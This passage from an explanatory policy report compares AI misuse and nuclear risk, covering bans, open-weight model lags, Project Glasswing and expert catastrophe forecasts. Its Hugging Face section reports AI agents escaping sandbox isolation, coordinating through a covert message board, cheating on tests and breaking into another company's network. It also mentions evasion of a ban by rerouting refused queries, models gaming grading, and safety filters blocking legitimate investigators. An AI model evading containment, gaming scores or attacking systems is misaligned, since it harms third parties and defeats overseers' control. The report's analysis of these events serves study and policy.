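Each developer sees only the use of its own models, but attackers often combine several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating studio, for example, used Claude for conversation and another company's model to generate pictures.

Bans can also push users to models that the company issuing the ban cannot monitor. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked requests from a platform serving virologists, one of whom wanted help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. It then changed its software so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic learned of this change because the platform's developer used Claude to write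 much of the code.

Developers know even less about how open-weight models are misused. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the engineer who built it with Claude did not stop it. Someone who used only open-weight models from the start might leave no record with any AI company.

Independent databases may not fill these gaps. The OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, draws on a news article about OpenAI's own findings. Treating the company's report, the article and the database entry as separate evidence would count one observation three times.

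Some features of the record may instead exaggerate misuse. Companies publish their most striking cases, which also makes the companies look vigilant. Anthropic leaves many victims unnamed, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

Government agencies can collect evidence from victims, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does, but victims may not know which model was involved in an attack or whether anyone ordered the attack.

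### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or had got around the safeguards on a company's hosted model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

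OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tried to isolate the agents, but the agents found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Many were stuck on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved, so they searched for answers on other companies' systems.

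The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through this improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 joined the attack.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check their method. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. At least one agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised.

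The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, so the direct harm was smaller than in some of the criminal cases.

OpenAI says that no human directed these actions, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The break-in was therefore a loss of control, not misuse. Human mistakes still contributed to it. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside investigators examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to cover. The account of events before and after that week therefore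 depends mostly on OpenAI.

An account of AI risk that covers only misuse would leave this event out. In the five days before OpenAI came forward, however, the available evidence was consistent with an attack by an unknown criminal. Other incidents in the records may also be in the wrong category.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of this kind across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

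### Defences that do not depend on intent

The Hugging Face break-in did not require anyone who wanted to commit a terrible crime. The rarity of such people is part of the case for treating misuse as limited, but it offered no protection here. OpenAI could not have prevented the break-in by banning a customer's account. Nonproliferation would not have prevented it either, because OpenAI already had the model and was not planning to release it.

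People who favour resilience can fairly reply that defences at the point of attack work whatever the attacker's motive. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, repaired the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew who was responsible. Those repairs protect it from criminals as well as from stray agents. AI also helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

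The AI models Hugging Face first tried for this analysis blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead. Delangue argues in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that every defender needs broad access to AI. The incident supports this, but OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the filters, which shows that defenders can also be equipped without publishing a model's weights.

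But these defences did not prevent the intrusion. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that one of the agents was in the company's system for about two and a half days before the main attack. The outcome also depended on the agents' goal, which was to find test answers. An intruder trying to cause harm might have used the same access to do much more damage.

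Controls inside OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. The company rebuilt the software store after an outage in early July, which erased the message board, but the agents had created a new one by 8 July. OpenAI did not discover the agents' activity until an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face told the public about the break-in.

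## How fast AI capabilities spread, and whether to restrict them or build defences

A hacker banned by an AI company can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or withdraw. How much that helps the hacker depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. The gap also determines how long defenders have to prepare for a new capability before anyone can download a model that has it.

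### How far behind open-weight models are

Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

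AISI published those results in July, when it was unclear whether open models would also match the jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that an open model has now come close. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

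Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Its *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* applies a similar method to hacking.

| Source and date | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
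| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November |

Some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

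Even so, a gap of ten months would be short compared with the decades over which nuclear weapons spread to nine countries.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Toner bases the case against long-term nonproliferation on the difference between targeting the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, and targeting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid. Because the cost of reproducing any particular capability keeps falling, a government that targets a fixed capability has to watch more and more people.

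Suppose a capability costs $100 million to develop today. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to reach $100,000 is

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(r)

A threefold yearly fall gives about 6.3 years, and a tenfold fall gives 3 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of the actual rate. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

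These rates cover only improvements in method. Computing power also gets cheaper, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying this rate by the rate of improvement in method gives the combined fall in cost.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate for methods, with no change in chip prices | 2.8-fold | 6.6 |
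| Epoch AI's rate for methods, plus cheaper chips | 4.2-fold | 4.8 |
| Amodei's rate for methods, plus cheaper chips | 6-fold | 3.9 |

The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a developer that spends $100 million on a leading model today would have to spend about $40 billion on one in 4.8 years.

However, terrorists and criminals do not have to wait for training to become cheap, because once one developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. For misuse, the lag of several months therefore matters more than the four or five years in the table. The table is more useful for judging how long an agreement among developers could last. A few companies that can spend $100 million might all agree not to publish a dangerous model, but such an agreement will no longer be enough when thousands of groups can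 train one for $100,000.

Running a model also gets cheaper. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. These costs are based on advertised prices, so part of the gap may come from differences in the companies' profit margins.

### Hardware, smuggling and theft

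AI capabilities may reach gaming chips sooner than Toner's estimate of a couple of years. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware were matching leading models within a year.

The best open-weight models are much larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of about 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most criminals would find it easier to rent a server. Rental companies could check their customers' identities, but this would help only until a smaller model could do the same work.

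Smuggling weakens export controls more when they aim to keep a fixed level of capability from spreading than when they aim to hold back a rival at the frontier. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, and a few smuggled shipments would supply that many. A rival developer would have to smuggle chips on an industrial scale to get the hundreds of thousands used to train a leading model.

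Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite the controls. This does not prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them.

The same lag limits what a thief can gain. Someone who steals a leading model's weights gets roughly what they could have downloaded five to seven months later. A terrorist group that plans for years might not think the theft worth the risk. But those months could be very valuable to a state trying to win a race, or to a criminal who wants to strike before defenders fix their software.

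### If uranium worked like AI

Enriching uranium has become easier since the 1940s because centrifuges use far less electricity than the huge plants that enriched uranium for the first American bombs. But better centrifuges do not reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. The IAEA's threshold for that amount is roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Toner imagines a world in which that amount keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

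Soil contains about three parts per million of uranium, so extracting the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 needed for a bomb would mean processing more than a million tonnes of soil. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, after ten years it would be less than half a gram, which is present in about 20 tonnes of soil, less than a small garden holds. Inspections would by then be much more intrusive and much less likely to work.

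### The case for lasting restrictions

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. They liken safeguards in AI models to the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders for known pathogens.

Their main reason is that attackers may keep an advantage even if everyone has the same AI. Power and water systems are slow to get security updates, and a pathogen multiplies on its own, whereas people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

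To address the falling costs that worry Toner, they propose that governments secure model weights and require safeguards as well as control chips. But securing weights protects only models that developers choose to keep private, so their plan would also need to stop every capable developer, including those in China, from publishing a dangerous model. They describe coordinating nonproliferation among countries as an open-ended problem with no purely technical solution.

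Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation worry more about AI escaping human control than about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Toner also suspects that they expect progress to be so fast that restrictions would only need to last a short time. If Toner is right, some of the public argument is about a policy that few of these advocates want.

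### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is brittle and harmful to liberty. They also argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They would strengthen defences that help in either case and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

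Their account of how slowly organisations adopt new technology is a problem for this plan. They point out that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, and that hospitals have good reason to be cautious with AI, since one widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. But the same caution delays hospitals that need better security, while criminals have no regulator to satisfy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar objection from Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

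Attackers are already experimenting with open-source AI agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found such agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restrictions would not make hospitals safer from the attacks they already face, and that defenders need access to capable AI too. This reply is persuasive as long as defences improve before the worst attacks become easy.

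### The case for a short delay

Toner's alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer. Developers would keep the newest models private for a while, and governments would use the time to prepare. For hacking, preparation could include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against many strains.

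Better forecasts would also lengthen the buffer, because defenders could start work before the capability arrived. This is a good reason to run uplift trials even when their results are uncertain.

Toner warns that this might not be enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Critical infrastructure might also be too hard to repair in time.

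### How long the Mythos delay lasted

The clearest test so far of a short delay is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones | 23 April | 16 days |
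| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably to Mythos 5 | November | About 7 months |

The date for GPT-5.5 comes from data Epoch AI published with its May estimate of the lag. The Council on Foreign Relations had cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, so even well-informed observers can greatly overestimate a lead.

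OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5 and ban people who misused it, and Fable 5 blocked hacking work that could be defensive or criminal. Nobody can enforce such controls on downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the delay before anyone could download a comparable model was at most about seven months.

### What defenders did with the time

Large companies used the delay well. In the first six weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of fixes.

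Progress was much slower for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in such software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some without outside review, to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629.

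VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes the result as even worse. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September, and calls this a "staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have fixed, even if they never replied to Anthropic. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, because it sells data about software flaws.

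The 15 new fixes are misleading for the same reason. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 fixes, 208 more than about eight weeks earlier. Even at that rate, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years. This estimate exaggerates the backlog, because some of those reports are probably wrong and many were recent, but seven months was clearly too short to fix the flaws in much open-source software.

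AI has made flaws easy to find, but people still have to check and repair them. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. The 94.2% accuracy rate doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed.

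Checking AI bug reports more thoroughly before sending them could help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster than volunteers. Anthropic's customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

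The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Withholding details protects users until fixes are ready, but it also prevents outsiders from telling how much of the improvement required restricted access.

### A fix can help the attacker

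Software stays vulnerable until users install a fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could write working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The period between publishing a fix and installing it has therefore become more dangerous. Anthropic's dashboard counts fixes but does not show how many users have installed them.

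VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued security flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time or because attackers had easier ways in.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October". It put a heavy strain on the specialists who respond to attacks, though Lambert suggests this may be "the system working", as more people join the effort to repair the internet. Software could become safer in the long run even if the rush to repair it creates dangers now.

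### What Glasswing means for the dispute

Restricting Mythos Preview gave large companies time to repair important software, which supports the policy of Hendrycks and colleagues. But Anthropic could not stop Moonshot from publishing a comparable model. A stronger version of the policy would require China's cooperation, and Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is a small sign that this might be possible. Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, and Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights to complete safety work. But the delay was short. Axios reported the restricted release on 14 August, and by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

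The encouraging result for Narayanan and Kapoor is that defenders achieved a great deal with AI, including with models that anyone could buy. However, Mozilla and the other partners benefited from getting Mythos Preview before potential attackers did, which happened only because Anthropic restricted access. The restriction also meant that Anthropic chose who got help first.

Glasswing fits Toner's proposal best, although the open-source backlog shows how easily a buffer can run out. Speeding up repairs may be more practical than extending the buffer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, 53% would be left. Another six months would reduce this to 28%, but doubling the monthly rate to 20% would leave 26% after the first six. A government can also pay for faster repairs at home without persuading a Chinese company to wait.

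In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. It also described security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a suggested fix or a warning, so that more defenders can benefit without being able to ask the model for an attack. This suggests that a company can share some benefits of a capability while restricting access to it, but only while the company controls the model's weights.

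The three sides agree on several points, despite their different slogans. Toner thinks controls on chips, weights and model behaviour might each have a place in a broader strategy. All three sides support checks on orders for dangerous biological materials and recognise that neglected infrastructure is vulnerable. They disagree most about how long restrictions can work and how much freedom people should give up to make them last.

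### Why biology may need different rules

Defenders against biological attacks need more warning than defenders of software. A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers at almost no cost, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and every person who needs it has to receive a dose. A seven-month delay that lets a browser company repair hundreds of flaws might achieve little against a new pathogen.

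Restricting biological help also blocks less legitimate work than restricting help with finding software flaws. Every software developer has a legitimate reason to look for flaws, but few people need advice on making a virus more contagious. AI companies could refuse such requests from the public but answer them for approved researchers.

Defenders can also intervene at the physical steps in biology without having to control AI. DNA suppliers can check orders however cheap AI becomes, so restricting materials could remain useful even after efforts to stop the spread of models have failed.

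In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from 2025 models, so defenders may have more time than Toner thought. AISI warns that its hacking results cannot show how far open-weight models trail in other fields.

A company can easily apply different rules to biology and hacking when a model runs on its own servers, but this becomes much harder once the weights are public. A developer deciding whether to publish a general-purpose model's weights therefore has to consider the most dangerous thing the model can do, even if most of its abilities would be safe to share.

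## Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Because there are no AI catastrophes on record, researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely they think one is. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is especially useful for the nuclear comparison because many of its participants estimated the probability of both AI and nuclear catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

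The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about geopolitics. From June to October, the participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised them. The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions it rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

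A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI forecasts come from Hadshar, and the nuclear forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
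|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Only the superforecasters' column compares the same people. The other column sets about 30 AI experts beside 13 nuclear experts.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and only 2% of nuclear ones. Participants pointed out that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and many remote islands. Remote populations would also be hard for an AI system to kill, but some participants thought it might use up resources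 that people need or make the planet uninhabitable.

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', while the nuclear experts' estimate was only twice the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to close these gaps and that neither side materially changed the other's views.

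Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Readers commenting on the announcement added that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who finished may not be typical of their fields.

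### How the forecasts have fared

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

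This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' doubts about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but a weaker reason to discount their doubts about whether it would kill anyone. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered it raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the two groups disagreed about more than the speed of progress.

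The record of experts and superforecasters on other subjects does not show which group is right. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and people's accuracy on those questions was unrelated to how worried they were about extinction.

### What experts said in 2026

The Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity, in two imagined futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for a catastrophe that AI causes:

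| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI already writes most of the leading developers' code, which makes it more than an assistant, so the lower row may be the better guide. However, robots are still far from matching people at physical work.

In the survey's rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, leaving a third for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else combined. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. The survey included no separate estimate for nuclear risk. The split between AI and other risks is also imprecise, because some respondents thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, and a nuclear war that began with an AI error could count as either AI risk or nuclear risk.

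### Estimates of misuse

Those figures combine misuse with accidents and loss of control. In the 2022 tournament, many of the arguments that AI could cause extinction were about systems that resist being shut down or compete with people for resources, so the extinction estimates are a poor guide to what terrorists might do with AI.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, come closer to measuring opinion about misuse. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question does not isolate terrorism, since people can also cause an epidemic by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the median expert's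 answers:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI equals a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should have risen fivefold. However, the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the participants may have overestimated what a high score on a written test would mean in practice.

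The last row of the table is encouraging, but it depends partly on keeping the weights of leading models private, and Chinese companies have continued to publish theirs.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only misuse by individuals, combining historical cases with expert judgement. If AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

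The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill at least 800 million people by 2100. That comes to at least 400,000 expected deaths a year, more than 30 times the misuse figure. The comparison is rough, because the two numbers come from different methods and the misuse figure leaves out terrorist groups, states and every weapon except pathogens. But it shows how misuse could be very dangerous without approaching the expected harm from nuclear war.

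Estimates for cybercrime look more like growth in a familiar problem. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from victims in 2025. The 2026 panel's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

Another 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues), seems much more alarming. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over a five-year horizon. On average, they put the chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI's "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5% without new precautions, but that category includes both misuse and loss of control.

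Most of the gap between these numbers and the others comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to, say, democracy or privacy. A cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions. They gave a chance this high even to the risk of AI performing worse for some groups of people than for others, which suggests that some experts were reluctant to give very small probabilities.

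Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise expert belief rather than real-world frequencies, and the same is true of every estimate here. A median of 3%, for example, means that half of the respondents gave 3% or more.

### Estimates of loss of control

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His warning is about loss of control, so it is not evidence that terrorists will use AI to kill millions. It also can't be compared directly with the other estimates, because "high" is not a number and people might survive a takeover.

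Researchers call a personal estimate of the probability of AI disaster p(doom), but they may have different outcomes in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

Estimates can differ widely even when people use the same definition of catastrophe. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

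Surveys of AI researchers can seem to contradict each other because they ask different questions. In a large 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use and another 10% misuse. A researcher who thinks that a takeover has a 10% chance and that fraud is certain could consistently report the 10% risk in the first survey and name malicious use as the greatest worry in the second.

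### Two kinds of uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the asteroid YR4 implies that a probability of nuclear war and a probability of AI catastrophe mean different things. Before someone tosses a coin, the chance of heads is 50%, and no amount of study will improve that estimate. After the coin has landed under the person's hand, an observer should still say 50%, but the answer is fixed and looking would reveal it. On this view, nuclear war is like the coin before it lands, and the danger from superintelligence may be like the covered coin.

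The contrast is less sharp in practice. Much of the disagreement about nuclear extinction in the 2022 tournament was about how severe a nuclear winter would be, which better climate models could help to establish. Participants also disagreed about how often nuclear war had occurred. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years, while others counted none, because neither killed 10% of humanity. Some of those who counted none used the "rule of three", under which something that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For 77 years, that upper limit is about 4% a year. AI misuse depends partly on whether a particular person decides to attack, which is more like the coin in the air.

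Does the distinction matter for a decision that someone has to make now? Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying an AI system brings a gain of 50 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is not, and that the chance of danger is 10%. The expected result is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55

so it is better not to deploy. This is true whether the 10% describes chance or ignorance.

Testing can help only if the 10% reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact rather than pure chance. In that case, a developer with a perfect test could deploy only if the system is safe. That plan has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the test is worth running. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. But the same reasoning favours waiting for the results, which may require the kind of restriction they oppose. If a rival will not wait, governments have to act on their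 current probability estimates.

The wide spread of estimates is a bigger problem for decisions than the kind of uncertainty. In this example, deploying is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below about 4.8%. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe is below that threshold, and the AI experts' estimate of 12% is above it. Averaging the two would hide this disagreement without resolving it.

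Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise the questions that forecasters answer. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but that the question defined parity as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. This objection applies much less to questions about deaths, though people could still dispute whether AI caused the deaths.

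### Compton's three in a million

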